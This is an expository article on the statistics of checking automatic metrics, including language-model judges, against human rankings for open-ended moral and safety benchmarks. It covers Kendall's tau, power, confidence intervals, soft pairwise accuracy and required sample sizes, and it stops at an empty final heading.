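# Statistical Power in Validating Automatic Metrics for Open-Ended Moral and Safety Benchmarks

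## How an automatic metric is checked against human rankings

An open-ended moral or safety benchmark tests how an AI model reasons about right and wrong, or what it does when safety is at stake. It consists of dilemmas, called scenarios, which the model answers in its own words, and a rule for scoring the answers, called responses. A benchmark soon yields more responses than people can read, so its builders use an automatic metric, which is any procedure that gives a response a number without a person reading it. Today the metric is often another language model. Because it stands in for human judgement, builders usually check it on a small sample of responses that people have also scored or ranked. How large that sample must be and what conclusions it supports are statistical questions.

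### Free text and the metrics that score it

*MoReBench* (2025), a typical benchmark of this kind, has 1,000 scenarios. The model advises a person in 58.6% of them and acts on its own in the rest, for instance as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. A multiple-choice question would record only whether the model bends the rules, not how it decided. *MoReBench* holds that such dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions, so it scores the reasoning by looking at which considerations the model raises and how it weighs them. Most earlier work scored only the verdict, according to the survey of moral benchmarks in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025).

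Free-text responses have no answer key, and reading them all takes a long time. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used the language model GPT-OSS-120B to make 25,352 separate annotations of moral reasoning. At two minutes each, a person would need about 845 hours to make them. The paper used people only in a smaller study, to check the automatic annotations.

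The oldest metrics measure a response's similarity to a reference text, an answer that a person wrote beforehand. BLEU, from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the response shares with the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, so paraphrases can count as matches too. Both metrics suit tasks where good answers resemble one another, but they work poorly for dilemmas because a careful argument for the opposite conclusion may share little with the reference. Other metrics are models trained to predict human ratings or labels.

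Rubric scoring replaces the reference with a list of criteria. In *MoReBench*, philosophers wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then marks each criterion as met or not. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), a later study that reuses the benchmark, explains that a response earns credit for meeting a positive criterion and for not meeting a negative one, and that the total is divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if the weights are +3, +2 and −3, a response that meets only the first criterion earns 3 + 3 = 6 points out of 8, or 75%, because it also gets credit for not meeting the third.

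A language model can also judge a response without a rubric by giving it an overall score. This is the easiest metric to set up and perhaps the hardest to interpret. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) cites evidence that such judges favour their own outputs and those of related models. Other kinds of metric have biases too. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published by the organisers of a large translation contest, ranks the entries automatically. It warns that this ranking might overrate systems that use a quality metric to choose among their own candidate translations, and says the official ranking will be based on human evaluation.

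### The grid of models and scenarios

The data for checking a metric form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each scenario. Each cell holds one response, its human score and its metric score. Twenty models and 100 scenarios make 2,000 cells.

Researchers commonly compare human and metric scores in two ways. Model-level agreement averages each model's scores over all scenarios, which gives a human list and a metric list of 20 numbers each, and compares the order in which the two lists rank the models. Response-level agreement compares the human and metric rankings of the 20 responses to each scenario, then averages the results over the 100 scenarios. Averaging scores before ranking the models smooths out errors on single responses, so a metric can do well on models and poorly on responses. In translation, for example, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that metrics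 built on large language models led the model-level ranking, while older metrics that compare a translation with a reference led at the level of single passages (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

Experience with such grids comes mainly from machine translation. Its yearly workshop, now the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), first compared metrics with human judgements in 2007 and has run a separate shared task for metrics since 2008. That year's call for entries, *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, 2008), asked developers to submit their metrics' rankings before the human evaluation was complete, so nobody could tune a metric to the answers. More than 100 people spent 266 hours on the human evaluation, according to *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch,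 Fordyce and colleagues, 2008). The 2025 round covered 48 metrics and 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair, and the series continued in 2026 (WMT, 2026). These methods carry over to moral benchmarks, but a metric's good score on news translation does not. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that the ranking of the metrics changed completely when professional translators' ratings replaced the original human ones. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) found that metrics fell well short of human agreement on chemistry texts, a domain new to them.

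### Kendall's tau for five responses

Suppose five models answer the scenario about the scarce medicine, and a person and a metric each score the responses from 0 to 100.

| Response | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 |
| B | 75 | 88 |
| C | 60 | 62 |
| D | 45 | 40 |
| E | 20 | 55 |

Five responses make ten pairs: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. A pair is concordant if human and metric put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. The person prefers A to B and the metric prefers B to A, so AB is discordant. So is DE. The other eight pairs are concordant. Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

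$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. The variants of tau differ in how they treat ties, but the example has none.

The number is easier to grasp as an error rate. If a share *w* of the pairs is discordant, the remaining 1 − *w* is concordant, so tau equals (1 − *w*) − *w*, or 1 − 2*w*. Turned round, this gives

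$$w = \frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

For the five responses, *w* is 0.2, which matches the two wrong pairs in ten. A tau of 0.5 means the metric gets one pair in four wrong. At 0.8 it gets one in ten wrong, and at 0.2 it gets four in ten wrong, close to the five in ten expected from a coin toss. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) derive the same relation in terms of correct pairs, as tau = 2 × (share of correct pairs) − 1. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) prefer reporting the share of correct pairs, because tau is not easy to explain.

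Kendall's tau, which counts pairs, is less sensitive to outliers than the more familiar Pearson correlation. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so one extreme point can dominate it. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which a single added outlier raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.99 while Kendall's is 0.82. Tau also suits how most people use a benchmark, which is to see which of two models is better. However, it ignores how far apart the scores are. The metric's mistake on D and E, which the person scored 25 points apart, lowers tau by the same amount as its mistake on A and B, which were 15 apart.

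Tau is also coarse when there are few items. With ten pairs it can take only eleven values, and 0.5 is not among them.

### Estimate, error, power and interval

The tau of 0.6 is an estimate from five responses, and five others would probably have given a different figure. The benchmark's builders want the true value, which is the tau between the human and metric rankings over every response of the kind the benchmark collects. Nobody can observe that value directly, so the builders need to know how far the estimate may be from it.

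A worthless metric's order has nothing to do with the human order, so its true tau is zero. Five responses can be ordered in 120 ways, and a worthless metric is equally likely to produce any of them. One of these orders has no discordant pairs, four have one, and nine have two. These 14 orders score 0.6 or better, so a worthless metric does so 11.7% of the time. This probability is the P value for an observed tau of 0.6. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a P value as the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if every assumption were correct, including the hypothesis under test.

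A type I error here is concluding that a worthless metric agrees with people. A researcher who accepted any tau of 0.6 or more would make this error with 11.7% of worthless metrics. By convention, researchers allow at most 5%. With five responses, that requires a tau of at least 0.8, which means no more than one discordant pair. Five of the 120 possible orders, or 4.2%, meet this threshold.

The stricter threshold also rejects good metrics. Suppose a metric's true tau is 0.5, which means it orders three pairs in four correctly. Its errors can be described with the Mallows model, a simple model in which each additional discordant pair multiplies the probability of an order by a fixed factor. With a factor of one half, tau averages 0.50 over many samples of five, but it reaches the threshold of 0.8 in only 31% of them. That 31% is the study's power, the probability that it detects an agreement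 of a given true size.

Researchers often plan for 80% power. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two studies each have 80% power and the effect is real, there is a 64% chance that both detect it and a 32% chance that only one does. A reader could easily mistake the second outcome for a conflict between the studies. Translation researchers noticed early on that short lists give unreliable correlations. Callison-Burch and colleagues had 6,400 human rankings of five translations each. Because five items were too few for a reliable correlation within each ranking, they pooled the pairs from all the rankings and counted how many each metric ordered correctly.

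Once the data are in, a confidence interval is more useful than a power calculation, which is for planning. The interval contains every possible true value of tau under which the observed result would not be unusual. For two discordant pairs in ten, the 95% interval under the Mallows model runs from about −0.30 to 0.95, which means the metric may get as many as 65 pairs in 100 wrong or as few as two. The failure to reach significance therefore does not show that the metric is bad, because five responses are too few to show much either way. Over many studies, intervals built this way cover the true value at least 95% of the time, provided that the model holds. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of experiments, found that people who see an interval are less likely than those who see only a P value to state flatly that an effect does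 or does not exist, although many still overstate how certain the interval is.

### Above zero and good enough

Validation studies often report that a metric's agreement with people is "significantly above zero", which is a low standard. If people tend to prefer longer responses, a program that only counts words will have a true tau above zero, and a large enough sample will make the result significant. With 200 independently drawn responses and no ties, a tau of 0.1 gives a one-sided P value of about 0.02, even though the metric orders 45% of pairs wrongly.

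Bland and Altman (1986) described the same problem with medical instruments in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, with a P value below 0.001, yet the small meter could read 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which was unacceptable for clinical use. They argued that two devices built to measure the same thing will almost certainly be related, so "the test of significance is irrelevant to the question of agreement". They also objected that correlation can be perfect even when one instrument reads double the other. That objection matters less for a benchmark that only ranks models, since ranks don't depend on scale, but a significant correlation with human rankings still doesn't show that a metric agrees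 with them closely.

Their remedy was to decide beforehand how much disagreement would be tolerable, and to use that figure both to choose the sample size and to interpret the result. For a metric, the corresponding figure is an acceptance threshold, set in advance as the lowest agreement at which its users would trust it for a stated purpose. A null hypothesis can use this threshold instead of zero. If the threshold is a tau of 0.5, the null hypothesis is that the true tau is 0.5 or less, and the metric passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above 0.5.

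The change greatly affects how much evidence a study needs. Suppose the metric put all five responses in exactly the human order. A metric that ranks at random does that once in 120 tries on average, so the result would be significantly above zero. But under the Mallows model, a metric whose true tau is 0.5 does it about one time in ten, too often to rule that value out at the 5% level. With five responses, even a perfect score could not show that the metric meets the threshold.

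## Choosing the claim to test and the unit to rank

A validation study can test whether a metric's agreement with people is above zero, above an acceptance threshold, higher than another metric's, or as high as another person's would be. Each claim supports a different use of the benchmark. The benchmark's builders must also decide whether to rank whole models or single responses.

### Four claims and their uses

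| Claim | Evidence needed | Use it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The metric's order is related to the human order | The interval for tau lies above 0 | Further work on the metric |
| The metric agrees with people closely enough | The interval for tau lies above the acceptance threshold | The purpose behind the threshold, such as a leaderboard without human ratings |
| Metric A agrees with people better than metric B does | The interval for the difference between their taus lies above 0 | Choosing A over B |
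| The metric agrees with people as well as a person does | Its agreement with a rater is no more than a small preset margin below a second rater's | Using the metric in place of a rater |

The best of several metrics may still not be good enough. In the 2025 WMT round, Lavie and colleagues ranked YiSi-1 first at the level of single passages. This 2019 metric, which compares a translation with a reference, got only 56% of pairs right, counting correctly predicted ties.

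Matching a human rater is also a relative standard. Most translations in that round had two human ratings, so the organisers could treat the second rating as if it came from a metric. In one test, metrics had to find catastrophic translations, defined as those the first rater scored below 10 out of 100. The organisers measured success with F1, which is high only when a metric finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For translations into Egyptian Arabic, the second rater reached 98% and the best metrics 84%. For Icelandic, the second rater reached only 46%, while the language model GPT-4.1 reached 54%. Matching a human rater is a weak result when human raters disagree this much, and raters of moral dilemmas may well disagree as often.

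None of the four claims establishes that a metric can classify a single response as acceptable or unacceptable. A metric might rank every response correctly without providing a cutoff between safe and unsafe ones. WMT26 (2026) made this classification a separate task, in which metrics label each translated passage as error-free or not.

### Ranking models or ranking responses

A leaderboard needs model-level agreement. Response-level agreement matters when people use the metric to find the worst answers for inspection, or when a developer trains a model on the metric's scores. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction for translation in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*. They tested metrics on ranking translation systems and, separately, on ranking different translations of the same passage. A system can use the second kind of ranking to choose among its own drafts.

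Results at the two levels can differ sharply. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human scores, for translation into English, was above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single sentences. In 2025, GPT-4.1 beat BLEU at the model level, by 0.849 to 0.770, and lost to it at the response level, by 0.489 to 0.543. (Each level has its own measure, so only figures from the same level are comparable.)

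Good response-level agreement does not guarantee a correct leaderboard, because averaging over scenarios removes only errors that vary from one response to the next. Suppose a language model used as a judge adds two points to every response from one model because of its style. On a single response, this bias may be hard to detect among larger errors. When the scores are averaged, the larger errors cancel but the two points remain, which may be enough to rank that model above another.

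### Three ways to group responses

Response-level agreement is itself ambiguous, because it depends on which responses a study compares with each other. Let $h_{ij}$ be the human score and $m_{ij}$ the metric score of model $i$'s response to scenario $j$, with $N$ models and $M$ scenarios. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three groupings. Pooling puts all the responses in one list:

$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} = \tau\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1,\,j=1}^{N,\,M}\big)$$

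Grouping within scenarios, the form of response-level agreement described earlier, averages the taus of the single scenarios:

$$\tau_{\text{within scenario}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \tau\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

Grouping within models does the same for the $M$ responses of each model:

$$\tau_{\text{within model}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tau\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

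With 20 models and 100 scenarios, pooling the answers yields 1,999,000 pairs. Only 19,000 of them, less than 1%, compare two answers to the same scenario. Most of the others compare different models' answers to different scenarios, which is rarely a comparison anyone wants.

A small grid shows what can go wrong. Suppose people give three models these scores:

| | Easy scenario | Medium scenario | Hard scenario |
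|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 62 | 32 |
| Model B | 84 | 54 | 24 |
| Model C | 76 | 46 | 16 |

Two other metrics ignore response quality. A "scenario detector" scores each response only by its scenario, giving about 90 points for the easy one, 60 for the medium one and 30 for the hard one. A "model detector" scores each response only by the model that wrote it, giving about 90 points for A, 60 for B and 30 for C. Small random differences break the ties in both.

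The nine responses make 36 pairs. The scenario detector correctly orders the 27 pairs whose scenarios differ and orders the other nine at random, so its pooled tau averages 27/36, or 0.75. The model detector correctly orders the nine pairs that share a scenario and orders the nine that share a model at random. It gets half of the remaining 18 right and half wrong, so its pooled tau averages 9/36, or 0.25.

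| Average tau | Pooled | Within scenario | Within model | Model level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario detector | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model detector | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scenario detector looks respectable when pooled, though its scores carry no information about which model answered better. The model detector is more worrying for a leaderboard, because it scores perfectly both within scenarios and at the model level. A judge might behave like this if it recognised a well-regarded developer's phrasing. Its agreement would then give the builders no evidence of how it would score a new model or a retrained version of an old one. If the models differed more than the scenarios did, the two pooled figures would swap, and the model detector would get the 0.75. The model detector's failure shows up only in the within-model grouping, while the scenario detector's shows up only in the within-scenario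 grouping and at the model level. A careful study therefore reports agreement both within scenarios and within models.

Translation researchers build such metrics on purpose and call them sentinels. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes two, one that uses only the source text and one that uses only the reference, so each gives every translation of a passage the same score. According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), earlier work with sentinels showed that pooling and within-model grouping may be unfair. WMT now groups by passage, which corresponds to a scenario in a moral or safety benchmark.

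The effect is milder in ordinary metrics. In the English–German results of Deutsch and colleagues, the metric COMET-QE had a pooled tau of 0.342 and a within-passage tau of 0.182, excluding ties. It therefore ordered 33% of pairs wrongly in the pooled comparison and 41% within passages. Part of the pooled agreement probably came from telling hard passages from easy ones.

### Why a thousand scenarios can leave six ranked items

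Suppose six models answer a thousand scenarios each. The study has 6,000 responses, but at the model level it compares two lists of six averages, which give 15 pairs of models. Adding scenarios makes each average more precise but does not increase the number of models.

Six models can be ranked in 720 orders. Of these, 20 (2.8%) disagree with the human ranking on at most two pairs of models, and 49 (6.8%) disagree on at most three. If the metric's ranking were unrelated to the human one, all 720 orders would be equally likely. To show agreement above zero at the 5% level, the metric can therefore disagree on at most two pairs, which means a Kendall's tau of at least 0.73. This threshold is the same whether each model's average comes from ten scenarios or a thousand.

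Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, ran into this limit with nine systems that turned data into text. People rated the systems' output for 223 inputs on three qualities, and Shimorina correlated the ratings with three automatic metrics. All nine correlations were significant across the roughly 2,000 individual texts, but only one was significant across the nine systems. This difference reflects the number of items more than the metrics, since most of the correlations for individual texts were only moderate.

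Correlations computed over very short lists of systems are also unstable. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) computed them for four German–English translation systems at a time. For the systems that people ranked second to fifth, BLEU's correlation with human scores was close to 1. For the top four it was close to −1, although the two sets had three systems in common.

Extra scenarios do help test the narrower claim that the metric orders these six models as people would. The sample is then the set of scenarios, and a thousand may be enough. But most benchmarks go on to score models that did not exist when the builders validated the metric, and for that use the sample is only the six models.

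### How the range of quality inflates agreement

Agreement also depends on how different the ranked items are. Almost any metric can tell a very bad model from a good one, so a few very bad models in the sample make every metric look better. Mathur and colleagues showed how large this effect can be with 22 English–German systems, two of them far worse than the rest. These are the correlations, in Pearson's coefficient:

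| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference translation, could distinguish a terrible system from the others, but apparently could do nothing else. Yet its correlation of 0.92 would have looked like strong evidence in a validation study.

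Tau limits the damage in long lists. An outlier belongs to $n - 1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, a share of $2/n$. If the metric and the humans both put it last, and tau among the other items is $\tau_0$, the full list has

$$\tau = \left(1 - \frac{2}{n}\right)\tau_0 + \frac{2}{n}$$

Two correctly placed outliers among 22 systems account for 41 of the 231 pairs. A metric that placed those two correctly and ordered the other 20 at random would average a tau of about 0.18, far below 0.92. In a list of four, however, a single item that is easy to place accounts for three of the six pairs.

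*SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used lists of that length. The benchmark tests AI systems that write survey articles about scientific fields, and a language model scores the articles' structure and content. To check the scores, doctoral researchers ranked four surveys on each topic, three from AI systems and one from human experts, without knowing who wrote them. Tau for structure was 0.805 with the human-written surveys and 0.610 without them. For content, it was 0.797 with them and 0.594 without.

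With $n = 4$, the formula turns 0.610 into 0.805 and 0.594 into 0.797. Both drops therefore match what would happen if the researchers and the metric had always ranked the human-written survey first. Among the AI-written surveys, which the benchmark exists to compare, the metric got about 20% of pairs wrong, compared with about 10% when the human-written surveys are included. For structure, the metric was almost certain to rank the human-written survey first, because it scores an outline by its similarity to the human-written one. Shimorina had left out human-written references for a similar reason, because the metrics would have given them perfect scores. Su and colleagues reported results both with and without the human-written surveys, so readers can see the difference.

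Mathur and colleagues propose a rule for finding outliers. They divide each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and call the system an outlier if the result exceeds 2.5. The rule uses only human scores because a sharp disagreement between the metric and the humans is evidence of a metric error, and removing the system would hide it. Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation with human scores. In English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its correlation was −0.77 when that system was included and 0.13 when it was removed. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

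For a moral benchmark, the validation sample should contain the kinds of comparisons that readers will make. If they mainly want to compare leading models, adding a small, old model whose answers barely make sense will raise tau without making the metric more useful to them.

A metric's measured agreement also depends on how the ranked models were trained. Some developers in the 2025 WMT round had tuned their translation systems to score well on particular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, the model-level agreement of the metric COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770. A language model that judges moral responses could likewise show lower agreement when it ranks models trained on its scores.

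### Pairwise accuracy over models

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, judged metrics by how often they pick the better of two systems. For each pair of systems, they took the difference in average human score and the difference in metric score, and checked whether the signs matched:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{metric}}) = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{human}})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

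For a single list without ties, pairwise accuracy carries the same information as tau, but it can also combine pairs from many separate comparisons. Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft had 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems, collected over nearly three years in campaigns that mostly compared two to four systems each. They could not compute a correlation over the whole collection because metric scores were on different scales across languages, but the direction of a score difference means the same thing in every language.

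| Pairs of systems | Number | COMET correct | BLEU correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human difference significant at the 5% level | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Significant at the 5% level but not at 0.1% | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |

COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, looks nearly perfect on the pairs that people could clearly separate. The figures imply that it was right on only about 70% of the other 1,627 pairs, and BLEU on about 60%. Some of these misses are due to noise in the human ratings. When people can hardly tell two systems apart, chance partly decides which one gets the higher average, and no metric can predict that. Dropping such pairs removes the noise but leaves an easier test. BLEU's accuracy on the remaining pairs is 88.2%, but it falls to 74.3% when only the closer ones are counted.

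### Soft pairwise accuracy

Thompson and colleagues keep all the pairs and give partial credit. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), compares how confidently the humans and the metric separate each pair of models. It expresses confidence as a one-sided P value from a permutation test. For models $i$ and $j$, the test takes their two scores on every scenario, swaps them or leaves them in place at random, and recomputes the difference between the averages. After 1,000 rounds, the P value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the real one. It is near 0 if $i$ is clearly better, near 1 if $j$ is clearly better, and about 0.5 if the scores cannot separate them. Running the test on the human scores gives $p^h_{ij}$, and running it on the metric scores gives $p^m_{ij}$. Then

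$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Take two pairs of models:

| Pair | Human P value | Metric P value | Credit in pairwise accuracy | Credit in SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| C and D | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

Human ratings place A above B with high confidence. The metric also ranks A higher, but with little confidence, so SPA deducts some credit while pairwise accuracy gives full credit. Neither the human ratings nor the metric clearly separates C from D, but they rank the pair in opposite orders. Pairwise accuracy counts that as a complete failure, while SPA treats it as near agreement. Over these two pairs, pairwise accuracy is 0.50 and SPA is 0.83.

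Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on six sets of WMT data from 2022 and 2023. When they removed translation systems at random, the ranking of metrics changed less under SPA than under pairwise accuracy in every set. SPA also gave narrower confidence intervals for the two strong metrics they examined, and did so with fewer passages. In one set, which had 14 systems and therefore 91 pairs, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, whereas SPA gave each metric its own value. On average, SPA found 31% more significant differences between metrics. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that SPA divided the metrics into 20 groups by statistical significance and pairwise accuracy divided them into 10, although no metric's score differed by more than 0.033 between the two measures.

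An SPA of 0.6 is poor, because a metric with a P value of 0.5 for every pair still scores at least 0.5. SPA also rewards a metric for matching the uncertainty in the human ratings. If people have rated too few scenarios to separate two models, a metric that correctly and confidently picks the better one loses points for its confidence. With many scenarios, most P values approach 0 or 1, and SPA approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy. Adding scenarios does not increase the number of pairs, which is only 15 for six models.

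WMT used pairwise accuracy at the model level from 2021 to 2023 and replaced it with SPA in 2024. Freitag and colleagues explained that pairwise accuracy raises or lowers a metric's score almost at random when the human ranking of two systems is close to arbitrary. They also removed one outlier system before computing agreement. For English–German, the metric XCOMET reached an SPA of 0.905 and BLEU 0.736. A sentinel that received only the translation, and so could not compare it with the source, reached 0.822. It had presumably learned to recognize the German that good systems produce, much as a model detector would.

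SPA remained the official model-level measure in 2025, when GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref, a metric built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, shared first place with 0.849 and 0.846. The sentinel given only translations fell to 0.572, but the 2025 set of languages was different and larger. WMT26 again planned to rank metrics by their correlation with human scores at both levels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes an alternative to SPA that also uses the scores of single passages to assess metrics at the model level. The paper argues that a measure's level should depend on its meaning and intended use, regardless of which scores go into the calculation.

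## How many ranked items Kendall's tau needs

How precisely a sample tau estimates the true tau depends mainly on *n*, the number of ranked items. For very short lists, counting the possible orders gives the answer, as it did for the five responses and the six models. Longer lists need formulas, which rely on assumptions that benchmark scores may not meet.

### The null distribution for short lists

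The metric's ranking can be built by inserting the items one at a time, in human order from best to worst. If the metric is worthless, the *i*-th item is equally likely to land above any number of the earlier items from 0 to *i* − 1. Each earlier item it lands above adds one discordant pair. The total number of discordant pairs, *D*, is therefore a sum of independent random numbers, and the probabilities of its possible values give the exact null distribution of tau.

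Four items have 24 possible orders, so a metric that ranks them at random matches the human order perfectly with probability 1/24, or 0.042. A two-sided test also counts a complete reversal as evidence of a relation, which doubles the P value to 0.083, so no result from a single list of four can reach the 5% level in a two-sided test. With five items, a perfect match has a two-sided P value of 0.017, but one discordant pair raises it to 0.083.

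| Items | Pairs | Lowest significant tau, two-sided 5% (discordant pairs) | Lowest significant tau, one-sided 5% (discordant pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | none | 1.00 (0) |
| 5 | 10 | 1.00 (0) | 0.80 (1) |
| 6 | 15 | 0.87 (1) | 0.73 (2) |
| 7 | 21 | 0.71 (3) | 0.62 (4) |
| 8 | 28 | 0.64 (5) | 0.57 (6) |
| 9 | 36 | 0.56 (8) | 0.50 (9) |
| 10 | 45 | 0.51 (11) | 0.47 (12) |

A one-sided test suits most validation studies, because a metric that ranks responses backwards is no more acceptable than one that ranks them at random. Researchers should choose the test before they see the data.

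Short lists make the sample tau noisy but not biased. Stepanov (2015), in *On the Kendall Correlation Coefficient*, proves that its expected value is the same for every *n* when the scores are continuous. Published values become biased when researchers publish only significant results. With ten items, a metric whose true tau is 0.3 would then be published only if its sample tau were at least 0.47.

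### The normal approximation

The random number for the *i*-th item has a variance of $(i^2-1)/12$. Adding these up over all *n* items gives *D* a variance of $n(n-1)(2n+5)/72$. Since tau equals $1 - 4D/(n(n-1))$, its variance for a worthless metric is

$$\operatorname{Var}_0(\hat\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

The distribution is already close to normal at ten items, so a researcher can divide tau by the square root of this variance and look up the P value. With ten items, the standard deviation is 0.248. If 13 of the 45 pairs are discordant, tau is 0.42 and the approximation gives a one-sided P value of 0.045, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the exact value is 0.054. They differ because *D* takes only whole-number values, while the normal curve is continuous. Subtracting half a step from tau, here 1/45, raises the approximate value to 0.054.

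With this correction, the lowest significant tau in a one-sided test is about 0.27 for 20 items, 0.16 for 50 and 0.11 for 100.

The same variance does not suit an interval around a nonzero tau, because it describes how tau varies for a worthless metric. A good metric's tau varies less, and if the true tau is 1, every sample gives exactly 1. For 20 items, the null formula still gives a standard deviation of 0.162, so an interval around a tau of 0.9 would run from 0.58 to 1.22, even though tau cannot exceed 1.

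Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the exact variance for one important case, in which human and metric scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation $\rho$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\left[1 - \frac{4}{\pi^2}\arcsin^2\rho + 2(n-2)\left(\frac{1}{9} - \frac{4}{\pi^2}\arcsin^2\frac{\rho}{2}\right)\right]$$

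The true tau in this case is $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$. Setting $\rho$ to zero gives the null variance. For 20 items, the standard deviation falls from 0.162 at a true tau of 0 to 0.122 at 0.5 and 0.064 at 0.8. An interval around 0.5 that used the null variance would be about a third too wide.

### Bonett and Wright's interval

An interval for tau should also be lopsided, because a sample tau of 0.8 has little room above it and plenty below. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, handle both problems with a transformation that R. A. Fisher introduced for Pearson's coefficient. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, stretches the scale near −1 and 1. On the stretched scale the spread of tau depends much less on its true value, so one formula can serve for all but very high values:

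$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\hat\tau \pm z\sqrt{\frac{0.437}{n-4}}\right)$$

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and tanh converts the two limits back to the scale of tau. The constant 0.437, from Fieller, Hartley and Pearson (1957), is a compromise, because the appropriate value depends on the true tau. In large samples of normal scores, the variance formula above gives 0.444 at a true tau of 0, 0.414 at 0.5 and 0.357 at 0.8.

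| Items | 95% interval, tau 0.3 | 95% interval, tau 0.5 | 95% interval, tau 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.01 to 0.56 | 0.22 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.65 to 0.74 |

A validation study that ranks 20 models and finds a tau of 0.5 has therefore shown that the metric gets between 15% and 39% of pairs wrong. Few people would use a metric that gets 15% wrong in the same way as one that gets 39% wrong. With 100 models and the same tau, the range narrows to between 20% and 30%.

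Builders who know how wide an interval they can tolerate can work backwards to *n*. For a total width *w*, from the lower limit to the upper, Bonett and Wright start from

$$n_0 = 4 \times 0.437\,(1-\tilde\tau^2)^2\left(\frac{z}{w}\right)^2 + 4$$

where $\tilde\tau$ is the tau that the builders expect. They round $n_0$ up, compute the width $w_0$ that the interval would have with that many items, and correct the first answer:

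$$n = (n_0 - 4)\left(\frac{w_0}{w}\right)^2 + 4$$

For an expected tau of 0.5 and a width of 0.2, both steps give 99 items. Halving the width to 0.1 takes 382.

| Expected tau | Items for width 0.3 | Items for width 0.2 | Items for width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65 | 143 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 99 | 382 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 73 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 49 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 27 | 93 |

The required number of items falls as tau rises, so overestimating tau when planning leads to a study that is too small. Bonett and Wright suggest computing *n* for both ends of tau's plausible range.

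### How many items it takes to pass a threshold

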